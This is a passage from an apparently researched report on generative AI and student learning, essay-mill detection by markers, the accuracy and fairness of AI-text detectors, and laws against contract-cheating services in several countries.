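The choice of model doesn't explain the pattern. Studies using GPT-4o found both a clear gain and the largest loss, and there were also losses with GPT-5, even though it is newer and was given the right answers in the experiments on fractions. Better models could still reduce learning by making automation use more attractive. In Contractor and Reyes's mathematical model, students have AI write the essay when its version is good enough compared with what they would write themselves. Current models meet that condition for more students than GPT-4o did.

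The delay before the test doesn't explain the conflicting results either. Both experiments in the table with a delayed test found gains, but Liu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse on a later test. More delayed tests would help, because students need to remember the material well after they stop using AI.

How AI's help related to the test explains more of the difference in results. In the experiments where people learned less, they could have AI perform the skill being tested, such as solving an equation or finding an error in code, so each answer they took meant one fewer attempt of their own. In the essay experiment, much of the test covered facts and ideas that a chatbot could explain. In the cover-letter experiment, the AI demonstrated the style that the test rewarded. An ordinary essay assignment combines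 these cases, because AI can explain the topic well but can also do the selecting, connecting and arguing that the student was supposed to practise.

This also makes an average across experiments hard to use. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments with students and found a mean gain of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Where students had an ordinary chatbot, the results ranged from −0.19 SD in Bastani's experiment to 0.67 SD among dental students in Wuhan who had ChatGPT alongside training videos. Many of the other experiments used AI designed to teach. The pool includes only students, so it leaves out the developers and the adults whom Liu and Lira recruited online. The average mainly shows that AI can help students learn under supervision, for a limited time, when they have agreed to take part in an experiment about learning.

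### Which experiments resemble buying an essay?

None of these experiments randomly assigned students to have a whole assignment done for them. The closest match is the automation users in Contractor and Reyes's study, who had ChatGPT write for them. But there were only seven of them, they chose to use it this way, and they still spent some of their time reading about the topic.

Liu's participants who typed "answer?" and copied the reply did much the same thing as the MIT students who copied their physics homework. Many of Bastani's pupils with the ordinary chatbot, and the developers who had AI write all their code, were probably doing this too. In all three experiments, access to AI lowered unaided scores on average. This supports the prediction that students who outsource their work do worse unaided, at least for skills learned by repeated practice, but it is weaker evidence about essays.

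Buying an essay is nothing like using an AI tutor that withholds answers, or asking ChatGPT to explain gene editing, as most of the Middlebury students who used it did. The cover-letter experiment is less clear-cut. Participants improved by looking at a finished letter, which is how essay mills claim their customers use a "model answer". But these participants had just learned what to look for, and they knew they were practising. A student who submits a model answer an hour before the deadline has little reason to study it.

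The same experiment shows that some practice is hardly worth protecting from outsourcing. People who had practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who hadn't practised at all, so they would have learned no less by outsourcing the exercise.

How much a student loses by using AI on an essay depends on how much of the work she skips. If she still studies the topic and leaves only the writing to AI, she might lose the 0.2 to 0.3 SD that writing to learn adds on average, though explanations from AI might make up for some of it. If she leaves the reading to AI as well, she could lose most of what the assignment would have taught her. At Middlebury, 35 minutes of work raised scores on an immediate test of the topic by about 1 SD.

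## Can markers recognise bought work?

Markers can often recognise bought work if they are told to look for it. In experiments at an Australian university, they identified roughly 50 to 60% of the bought assignments, and about 80% after a three-hour workshop. In ordinary grading they seem to notice almost none. But markers who are looking for bought work also suspect many honest students, and in a normal class most of their suspicions would probably be wrong. This fits the prediction that detection catches some cases and accuses some innocent students, so a university needs other evidence before it can penalise anyone.

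### The Deakin experiments

Essay mills often promise that nobody can detect their work. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) tested this in *Can markers detect contract cheating?* by paying seven experienced markers at Deakin University to mark the same 20 psychology assignments. Students had written 14 of them, and the researchers had bought the other six. The markers knew they were looking for bought work. They caught 62% of it and cleared 96% of the students' own work.

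Markers' sensitivity is the share of bought work that they flag, and their specificity is the share of students' own work that they leave unflagged. Neither figure means much alone, since a marker who flagged every assignment would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Times Higher Education's *'Undetectable' ghostwriters rumbled by markers* (2017) reported that some markers caught every bought assignment, while some wrongly flagged as much as 11% of the honest work. The second claim can't be right, because a marker with 14 honest assignments could wrongly flag one (7%) or two (14%), but not 11%. The figure is probably the upper end of the margin of error for the whole group.

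The second experiment, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), was larger. Fifteen markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology each judged 20 assignments from their own course, six of them bought. They then attended a workshop, where they debated whether four of the assignments that had fooled the most markers were bought, and then learned the answers. Each group also wrote its own list of warning signs. After the workshop, the markers judged 20 new assignments.

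Sensitivity rose from 58% to 82%. Specificity went from 83% to 87%, a change small enough to be chance.

No comparison group judged two batches without a workshop, so practice or an easier second batch could explain some of the gain. The two marketing markers also accounted for over a third of the extra detections, going from catching a third of the bought work to catching all of it. Without them, sensitivity would have risen by about 18 percentage points instead of 24.

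### The signs markers used

In the first experiment, markers most often flagged an assignment because it didn't address the key questions, was poorly structured, lacked a required section or contained little psychological theory. *CRADLE suggests... How to detect contract cheating* (Sutherland-Smith, Dawson and Dullaghan, 2018) reports, for example, that the mills supplied medical theories of development when asked for psychological ones. The mills also tended to leave out tables, figures and personal reflections.

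These mistakes make sense for a writer who has never attended the course. *Impossible to prove?*, a guide for Australian university staff, adds that ghostwriters save time by reusing old material, and that students may send them only part of the instructions. The finished work can contain irrelevant or invented references, and websites listed as accessed before the student had enrolled.

An honest student who skipped the lectures could make many of the same mistakes. Some signs are also hard to use. *Impossible to prove?* treats a text match above 30% as suspicious, but also treats a match of 5% or less as suspicious because scholarly work quotes and cites sources. The two essays that Medway and colleagues bought scored 24% and 14%, between the two limits.

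The lists from the Deakin workshop differed more than they agreed across subjects. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish their own views on which features revealed the bought work, partly because mills could use them to improve their products. Lancaster, Draper and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Policies to Address Historic Contract Cheating*, report that ghostwriters now use AI to prepare assignments. An AI model that has the full instructions is unlikely to omit a required table, so missing sections are probably a weaker sign of bought work than they were in 2017.

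### Why markers miss it in ordinary grading

For *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?* (Lines, 2016), a historian at the University of New South Wales bought 26 essays on the end of the Second World War and had academics grade them as ordinary student work. Eighteen passed, and none of the markers suspected anything. Yet the essays contained clues, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016). Some used American spelling or odd synonyms, apparently from a thesaurus, and the file's properties could name the ghostwriter as the author.

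The ten academics who marked essays for Medway and colleagues didn't detect the cheating either, but their comments show that they noticed some of the same weaknesses as the Deakin markers. They criticised one essay for not directly answering the question and the other for relying too much on textbooks. Faults like these made the Deakin markers suspicious, but the ten academics treated them as reasons for a lower mark.

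A marker in ordinary grading decides how good an essay is, and the obvious explanation for a weak essay is that a weak student wrote it. Telling her that some of the essays are bought gives her a second explanation for the same faults. It probably also leads her to flag essays on less evidence, so she catches more bought work and suspects more honest students. At Deakin a wrong suspicion had no consequences, because no student would face a hearing and no marker would have to do the paperwork.

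Nobody asked the markers in the earlier studies who had written the essays, so some may have had doubts they did not report. The gap between the two kinds of study may therefore exaggerate how much better markers get at recognising bought work when they are looking for it.

Markers who are warned to look for bought work can still miss it. Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America* describes an American television test in which four former admissions officers tried to find the one bought essay among five, and all of them chose wrong. The result is less damning than it sounds, because four people guessing at random would all choose wrong 41% of the time.

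In ordinary grading, a marker who knows whose essay she is reading may notice that it is far better than anything the student has written or said in class. Anonymous marking prevents this comparison, so the markers at Deakin could not make it.

### Comparing an essay with earlier ones

Software can make a similar comparison for markers who don't know the student. Turnitin's Authorship Investigate measures features such as sentence length and complexity, and alerts the marker if an assignment falls outside the range of the student's earlier work. Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) describes a test of an early version at Deakin. Twenty-four markers each judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones. They then saw the software's report, based on seven earlier assignments by each student, and could change their minds.

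The share of bought assignments that markers detected rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false accusations. Some of the improvement may have come from simply taking a second look, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without a report. Turnitin funded the study and employed one of the researchers, though they had agreed in advance to publish whatever they found.

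*Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry*, a pilot of three programs that compare writing styles, found average accuracies ranging from 33% to 88.9%, depending on the software. All such programs need earlier work that the student wrote themselves. Lancaster told Times Higher Education that he had seen a mill advise students to keep hiring the same writer. If they do, the software will find a consistent style because the same ghostwriter wrote all the work.

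### How many suspicions would be right?

In the Deakin experiments, 30% of the assignments were bought. In a real class the share is much lower, and this makes a flag less reliable even if the markers are equally skilled:

share of flags that are right = bought essays flagged ÷ (bought essays flagged + honest essays flagged)

Suppose 80 of 1,000 essays are bought, which is close to Curtis's estimate for Australian students. Trained markers would catch about 66 of the 80 (82%) and wrongly flag about 120 of the 920 honest essays (13%). Only about 35% of their 186 flags would be correct. The table compares trained and untrained markers in both experiments.

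| Markers | Bought essays flagged (of 80) | Honest essays flagged (of 920) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, second experiment | 46 | 156 | 23% |
| Trained, second experiment | 66 | 120 | 35% |
| Untrained, first experiment | 50 | 37 | 57% |

The markers in the first experiment do best here, although they catch fewer bought essays than the trained markers. When honest essays are so common, a small change in specificity matters more than a large change in sensitivity.

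Eighty bought essays in 1,000 is probably too high an estimate, because Curtis estimated the share of students who had ever bought work, and most of them presumably wrote some of their other essays. If only 20 of the 1,000 were bought, about 11% of the trained markers' flags would be right. But markers who expected little cheating and had to defend their suspicions would probably flag fewer essays, so their flags would be right more often, though they would miss more bought work.

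Adding a second marker probably helps less than it would if markers' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, if two trained markers both had to flag an essay, about 78% of the joint flags would be right in the example with 80 bought essays. But markers' mistakes are probably related, since more markers misjudged some assignments at Deakin than others. An honest essay that looks odd to one marker will often look odd to the next. A different kind of evidence, such as login records, helps more, because a student with an odd prose style is no more likely than anyone else to have odd login records.

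### From suspicion to proof

Australian universities usually decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that cheating must be more likely than not. A flag with a 35% chance of being right does not meet that standard. TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), the regulator's guide for investigators, warns that a few signals are not enough for a finding, and treats a marker's suspicion as the start of an investigation. *Impossible to prove?* names the same standard but sets a higher bar in practice, asking for evidence that cheating is "not only probable, but highly probable".

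Markers can look for evidence in the file itself. A Word document can record its author, creation date and total editing time. Word also attaches a code to the text added in each editing session. An essay written over a week should contain many of these codes, while a long passage with a single code may have been pasted in. There are innocent explanations, such as working on a friend's computer or copying the final text into a clean file. A student who did this should be able to produce drafts, but drafts are not conclusive either, since the mill that Sokol used offered to sell him an outline.

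The student also has a right to reply, usually in an interview. TEQSA advises investigators to ask for information, such as how the student researched and developed the assignment, instead of making accusations. Someone who wrote an essay should be able to explain it, though Dawson and Sutherland-Smith point out that students working in a second language may do badly in an oral examination. In *How well do students know their writing?*, Quesnel and Stoesz (2025) piloted software that quizzes students about their own text.

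TEQSA also recommends an approach from the University of New South Wales called "Courageous Conversations", in which students who admit misconduct avoid the most serious penalties. TEQSA describes it as highly effective at resolving cases, but a resolved case may still be decided wrongly, because an innocent student who fears expulsion also has a reason to confess.

Staff never refer many of their suspicions. In a survey of staff at eight Australian universities, two-thirds had suspected at least once that a student had outsourced an assignment. Almost half of those staff typically did nothing or handled it themselves, according to Times Higher Education, and most who didn't refer cases thought they would be impossible to prove. Yet the cases that staff did refer ended in a finding more often than not. These answers suggest that somewhere between a quarter and a half of suspicions led to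 a finding. This estimate is very rough, because the survey counted staff, not cases, and a third of those who had referred cases didn't know the outcome. Staff also probably referred their strongest cases, so the success rate is a poor guide to the suspicions they dropped.

Investigators do better when they look beyond a single essay, because they can find patterns that a marker reading one essay at a time could hardly discover. In a case that TEQSA describes, they found that students' logins to the university's learning platform changed location faster than anyone could have travelled. The students' documents had inconsistent data about their origins, and many of the students had barely looked at the course material except for the assessments. A committee found that 66 students had engaged in contract cheating, in an average of ten subjects each.

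Deakin has also moved towards searching its records. It proved 99 cases of contract cheating in 2019 and 514 in 2022, according to the university's *Student Academic Integrity 2022 Annual Report*, which attributes the increase to Turnitin's authorship software and a program of Deakin's own. Staff were still reporting relatively few breaches. Students appealed against 84 decisions in 2022, covering all kinds of breach, and won at least partly in 13.

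By 2024 the number of proven cases had reached 1,179, according to Deakin University's *Student Academic Integrity 2024 Annual Report*. That is about two for every 100 enrolments, and some students had several cases. Of the 1,179 cases, 427 involved generative AI. A student who uses a chatbot on her own laptop leaves no ghostwriter's name in the file and no login from another country, though a long pasted passage may still show up.

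## Can AI-written work be detected?

Software can recognise most unaltered essays that an AI assistant wrote from a simple prompt. In four independent tests from 2025 and 2026, the most accurate detector, Pangram, missed at most 3% of such texts and wrongly flagged at most 2% of human ones. Detectors do much worse on short coursework, on text that a person wrote and an AI edited, and on text that someone has disguised. Even when a detector is right, the university has little evidence to show the student, because no original exists to compare the essay with.

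### How detectors work

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and the simplest detectors use those probabilities. They run a finished essay through a model and record how likely each word was. AI assistants tend to choose likely words, so an essay with few surprises looks machine-made. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the words' probabilities)

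If a language model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) would be 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely choices. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, GPTZero uses perplexity together with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability of the words varies across the text.

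A definition, a description of a lab method or an essay in simple English may be predictable even when a person wrote it. Some newer detectors allow for this by comparing the probabilities from two different models.

Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, use a neural network trained on large numbers of human and AI-written texts to tell the two apart. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrain it on those. A trained network can pick up subtler patterns than predictability, but it's hard to say which patterns led it to flag a particular essay. Its makers also have to update it as new AI models appear.

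Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an essay counts as AI-written. A higher threshold means fewer honest writers are wrongly flagged, but more AI text gets through.

### Why a score is not a source

When text-matching software flags a passage, a marker can compare it with the source. The student can see the evidence and answer it, perhaps by pointing out that the match is a stock phrase or a quotation. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) recalls that, in his decade of building such software, a matched sentence and a publication date would settle a hearing, but he writes that with AI "there is no source to match."

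Guidance from the University of Oxford calls AI detection a "statistical guess" and points out that staff can't check whether it is right about real student work. Detection scores are also easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. A student accused based on that score would need to know which of these it measures.

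In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue that universities shouldn't use detectors, partly because nobody can tell a false positive from a genuine case. That is true of a single essay, but researchers can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on work from before ChatGPT. In 2026, after the detector Pangram flagged a surprising number of submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers ran it as a control on papers that another conference had accepted in 2022.

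A detector's low error rate is a good reason to look more closely at a flagged essay, but it doesn't protect a student who is wrongly flagged, because nothing in the score distinguishes her from one who cheated.

### Tests on unedited text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 pre-2020 human passages, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and on AI versions of each. Epoch AI used 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 published writers and AI passages from three models current in mid-2026. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 642 journal article abstracts. The table shows the share of human text that each detector wrongly flagged and the share of plain AI text that it missed. Ranges in the table cover different genres, models or periods.

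| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: human text flagged | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas: AI text missed | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI: human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Epoch AI: AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues: human text flagged (2013–15) | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues: AI text missed | 3% | 15–16% | Not tested |

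These results are very good, and they have changed at least one critic's mind. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth published a correction after returning to the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists. He now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by AI, though he still distrusts the error rates that the companies report.

Jabarian and Imas's figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts they tested it on. Even with that advantage, a free detector did far worse, wrongly flagging 31% to 78% of human passages. A teacher who uses the first detector that comes up in a search can't assume that it performs as well as the ones in the table.

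A detector that produced no false positives in a test of 495 passages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each writer supplied five passages. At a university that checks 75,000 papers a year, a 0.6% rate would mean 450 wrongly flagged papers.

None of these texts were student essays. The largest test on student work, reported in *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026), ran 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. The 13 included both commercial and open-source tools, so the best may have done better than the overall result suggests. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a smaller study in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments an AI score of zero.

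### Edited and mixed text

Few students who use AI hand in its first answer untouched. When Epoch AI had models imitate the style of particular writers, three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of it.

Rewriting tools sold to defeat detectors can lower detection rates much more. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero missed over 96% of the abstracts that AI had written or revised once one such tool had reworked them. Jabarian and Imas had found a year earlier that Pangram held up well against a different tool. Both results can be right, because the makers of detectors and rewriting tools keep updating their products. A university that buys a detector based on last year's test may therefore get quite different results.

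The hardest cases for a misconduct panel are essays that students wrote themselves and then polished with AI. Karr and colleagues simulated this by having a model lightly edit human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. So a student who polished her own essay with AI could be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write the whole essay and then disguised it.

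Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the course's rules. GPTZero's "AI written" category deliberately includes human text that AI has rewritten, so many of the flags are correct by its own definition. They identify a breach if the course forbids AI rewriting, but not if it allows help with language. In either case, the marker can't tell from the score who did the thinking. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after testing detectors on texts with varying amounts of human work. Some detectors did well on texts written entirely by AI, but performance fell sharply on human texts that AI had revised.

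Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on recent abstracts as the journals published them. Pangram flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. They take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, and they did find that abstracts with more long and academic words tended to score higher. But neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013–15 in any of the four fields. A simpler explanation is that many authors were using AI to write their abstracts by 2023, perhaps more of them in theology than in chemistry.

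### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, described in *Who Wrote This?*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors flagged only 11.6% on average, even though AI had now helped write them.

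Using several detectors wouldn't have protected these students. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays, and all seven flagged 18. If the detectors' errors had been unrelated, all seven should have agreed on about three essays at most. Their errors overlapped because they all treated plain, predictable English as a sign of AI.

Newer detectors seem to have largely fixed this. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three application cycles before ChatGPT was widely available, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. These applicants probably wrote better English than many first-year students do, and the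 researchers counted only GPTZero's high-confidence results. Still, the essays were real, and there were far more than 91 of them.

Some detectors still falsely flag writing by non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT was released. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four simple detectors based on word probabilities flagged nearly everything, while one that compares two models flagged almost nothing. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, and a detector that flags every manuscript may just have a badly set threshold. The results do show that detectors vary too much for a general claim that they are biased or fair to be useful.

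Second-language writers may now also risk being questioned about AI use that their university allows. By the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of American ones. If the false-positive rates are as low as they appear, most of the flagged applicants used AI, which the programme prohibited. But some may have used it to translate or tidy up what they had already written. A university that allows such help but relies on a detector would ask a disproportionate number of international students to explain themselves, even if the detector classified every text correctly.

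### What human readers notice

Early trials suggested that markers rarely notice AI-written work. Staff at the University of Reading failed to spot most of the AI-written exam scripts. Alexander Kofinas and colleagues studied the marking and moderation of "authentic" assignments, which imitate workplace tasks. In 2025, they reported in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* that AI-generated work could "pass the scrutiny of experienced academics" (quoted in Jisc, 2025).

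People are better at spotting AI-written work when someone asks them to look for it, as markers were with bought essays. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

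The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In the real admissions rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of otherwise similar applicants, although nobody had screened the essays or accused anyone. Other differences between applicants could explain part of that gap. If suspicion explains the rest, honest applicants who happened to write like an AI would also have been less likely to get in, and would have had no chance to reply.

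People who use AI a lot can be much better at detecting AI-written work. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half of them AI-written. In the first batch, the four who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. This was close to chance, though they were confident in their judgments. The five who often wrote with AI caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%.

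Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or disguised. Their majority vote was wrong only once. Pangram made a few more errors, wrongly flagging 3 of the 150 human articles. The experienced users recognised words that AI overuses, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings, and they knew that grammatical mistakes point to a human author. The others tended to suspect any fancy vocabulary.

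Individually, they were less reliable. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Another caught only 17% of the articles from a newer model and none of the disguised ones. A university that relied on a single marker might get one as unreliable as either of these, and a panel of five cost $10 per article. Professional journalism may also be easier to tell from AI writing than an essay by a nervous first-year student, which can be formulaic even without AI. Many markers now use AI themselves and may have improved since the Reading trial, but only a test on student essays would show whether they have.

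### Records of how the student wrote it

Because the finished text proves little, some teachers ask for drafts or a document's version history, or have students write in software that records the process. These records can help honest students defend themselves against a false flag. Karr and colleagues recommend that staff never act on a detector score without also looking at the drafting history.

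Such records are becoming less trustworthy too. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports on a New York Times investigation that found TikTok and YouTube tutorials promoting rewriting tools, as well as tools that simulate typing to make a finished AI essay look like the product of an ordinary writing session. Some companies offer tools both for detecting AI writing and for producing it. Grammarly offers teachers a checker that examines a document's history, and the same app will generate text and rewrite phrases that might set off a detector. GPTZero, which sells a detector, can also write a complete paper with citations. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

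Even a genuine record of the writing process shows only that the words appeared gradually, not where the ideas came from. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, adds that documenting every step can become a burden that distracts students from the assignment. An incomplete record isn't evidence of cheating, because many people write in one long sitting or start on paper.

### Switching detectors off

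Do describes how Vanderbilt University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector after a simple calculation. Turnitin had reported a false-positive rate of about 1%, and Vanderbilt had submitted around 75,000 papers the previous year, so it could expect about 750 false flags. That figure is slightly too high because it treats every paper as honest, but the real number would still have been in the hundreds. Several other American universities moved away from AI detectors around the same time. In October 2026, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* reported that American universities were turning away from the software even as chatbots made cheating easier than ever.

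The University of Kentucky has no licence for a detector, and CELT advises staff against using one. Besides inaccuracy, its reasons are that uploading essays may breach students' privacy, that constant checking can damage their trust in the teacher, and that people tend to believe a number from a machine even when they know it can be wrong. CELT also discourages teachers from hiding instructions in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

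It's hard to say how many students have got into trouble because a detector was wrong, since a student wrongly found guilty looks the same in the statistics as one who cheated. University of Kentucky CELT refers to a growing record of complaints from students and families, and Goldbach warns that a university can lose in court when it has to defend a detector's score. AI for Education's *AI Detection Fails (Again)* mentions a student at the University of North Georgia who was put on academic probation for using Grammarly. The problem there may have been an unclear rule more than a faulty detector, since Grammarly can be used both to fix punctuation and to write whole paragraphs.

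### The case for keeping the score

Defenders of detectors mostly agree that a score should never decide a case. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* would treat a high score, especially one above 60%, as "one key indicator" to weigh alongside the university's policies and how open the student has been. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends training and responsible use over a ban, under a policy set by the institution rather than improvised by individual teachers. Even Do, who worries mainly about unfairness, thinks a score is defensible as a reason to ask a better question.

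The best argument for this position is that markers will still have suspicions without a detector, and in the admissions study their suspicions were far less accurate than commercial software. A university that switches off its detector for fairness may end up relying on staff who find good vocabulary suspicious.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a university decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then set the detection threshold to match. For education they recommend a strict limit, partly because it should spare students who used AI only for light help with language. But Karr and colleagues found that raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed the share of lightly edited abstracts it flagged, which stayed at 80% or more. A strict threshold can protect students who used no AI, but it may do little for those who used it with permission.

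A detection score can be "one piece of evidence" only if there is other evidence. A marker who finds an essay suspiciously smooth after seeing a score of 95% may only be agreeing with the software. Drafts or an interview would give the panel information that the score didn't.

### AI text compared with bought essays

AI text is easier to recognise than a bought essay, but it is harder to prove that a student submitted it. Ghostwriters write differently, so software needs a student's earlier work to notice a change of author. Millions of people use the same few AI models, so detectors can learn the patterns in the models' writing without knowing anything about the student. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 80 of them outsourced, only about 35% of the trained markers' flags would be correct. A detector that caught 95% of the 80 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 76 correct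 flags and 9 false ones, making about 89% of its flags correct.

That advantage depends on students not disguising the text. If they did, and the detector caught only 10% of the 80, it would raise 8 correct flags, while the number of false flags would stay at 9.

Investigators can often find more evidence when a flagged essay came from a mill, since a purchase involves a seller, a payment and messages. Any record of a chatbot conversation is usually in the student's own account, which the university can't access. Proving a purchase also settles the case, while proving that the student used AI on the text may only lead to a dispute about what the course permitted.

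Contract cheating and AI cheating are also merging. If ghostwriters now use AI to prepare assignments, as Lancaster and Draper report, an AI detector may sometimes flag a bought essay, even though the student could truthfully say that she never used a chatbot.

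## Have laws against cheating services worked?

Laws against cheating services have cost a few sellers money and blocked some websites, but nobody has shown that they reduced cheating. England, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand all ban supplying students with assignments, and Australia has done the most to enforce its ban. In March 2026 an Australian court ordered Chegg, an American homework-help company, to pay A$500,000 for answering three pieces of assessed work. By then Chegg had already lost almost two-thirds of its subscribers. Fewer than 1.5% of them were in Australia, so Australian law can't be the main reason.

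This fits the prediction that laws against suppliers change little. But there has been so little enforcement that it's hard to know what a well-enforced law would do.

### Four bans compared

California banned the sale of term papers in 1976. *AI providers as criminal essay mills*, a 2024 paper that compares laws on contract cheating, counts 17 American states with a law of this kind. New Zealand's ban dates from 2011 and is now part of the *Education and Training Act 2020*. Ireland added a ban to its *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) Act 2012* in 2019. Australia followed with the *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020), and England with the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*. All four countries also ban advertising, and their laws target suppliers, leaving universities to deal with the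 students.

| | New Zealand | Ireland | Australia | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law bans | Completing or providing an assignment or exam answers | Doing all or part of an assignment in the student's place; providing an assignment or exam answers | Providing or doing work that forms a substantial part of an assessment | Completing all or part of an assignment, as a business |
| Must the supplier know or intend? | Must intend to give an unfair advantage | Not for doing the work in the student's place; must intend an unfair advantage when providing an assignment | Need not know that the work is for assessment | No, but has a defence if it could not reasonably have known |
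| Who enforces it | Qualifications Authority (NZQA) and police | Quality and Qualifications Ireland (QQI) | TEQSA | Police and Crown Prosecution Service |
| Maximum penalty | NZ$10,000 fine | €100,000 fine and five years in prison | Two years in prison and 500 penalty units (A$156,500 in July 2023); five times the fine for companies | A fine |

The English offence applies only to businesses. Australia reserves prison for commercial suppliers, but TEQSA can seek civil penalties against people who help for free. A woman who writes her brother's essay as a favour could therefore face a penalty in Australia but not in England. The Irish and New Zealand offences don't depend on payment.

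Mills usually claim to sell model answers, not work to submit, so it matters what the law requires a supplier to know. A 2017 study cited in *AI providers as criminal essay mills* found such a disclaimer on all 26 sites it examined. In New Zealand, a prosecutor has to show that the seller intended to give the student an unfair advantage, and a disclaimer makes that harder. In England, the seller has to prove that it didn't know the work would be submitted, and a clause in its standard terms isn't enough.

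Legislators tried to keep ordinary help legal. IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services* reprints an official Australian example for professional editors. In it, a doctoral student pays an editor to fix the grammar and formatting of her thesis. Her university allows this, and the editor commits no offence because the editing isn't a substantial part of the task.

### Enforcement so far

New Zealand's maximum fine for selling cheating services is small, but the police have taken a lot of money from one group of sellers. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, reports that in 2018 five traders linked to a website called assignment4u paid more than NZ$2 million to settle with the police. The police believed that 11,549 assignments had sold for about $400 each. At that price, 25 sales would cover the maximum fine. But the police could also use a general law on the proceeds of crime, and in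 2014, in what was probably an earlier stage of the same case, they used it to have a court seize a seller's property.

Even so, two of the traders alone had taken in $4.7 million, so the business may have been profitable after the settlement. Similar services stayed easy to find. The auction site Trade Me removed three essay listings after Consumer NZ asked about them, but within four days the trader had posted almost identical ones. NZQA notes that most cheating services work across borders, which makes it hard for any one government to pursue them.

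Prosecutors in England had not brought a case by the time *AI providers as criminal essay mills* appeared, and it isn't clear that they have brought one since. No education regulator there is responsible for investigating, so a case depends on the police and prosecutors taking an interest. Supporters of the law didn't expect many convictions. Times Higher Education's *Judge contract cheating law 'on culture change, not prosecutions'* (2022) reported a Quality Assurance Agency official's view that the law's value lay in stopping adverts and removing the excuse that essay mills were legal.

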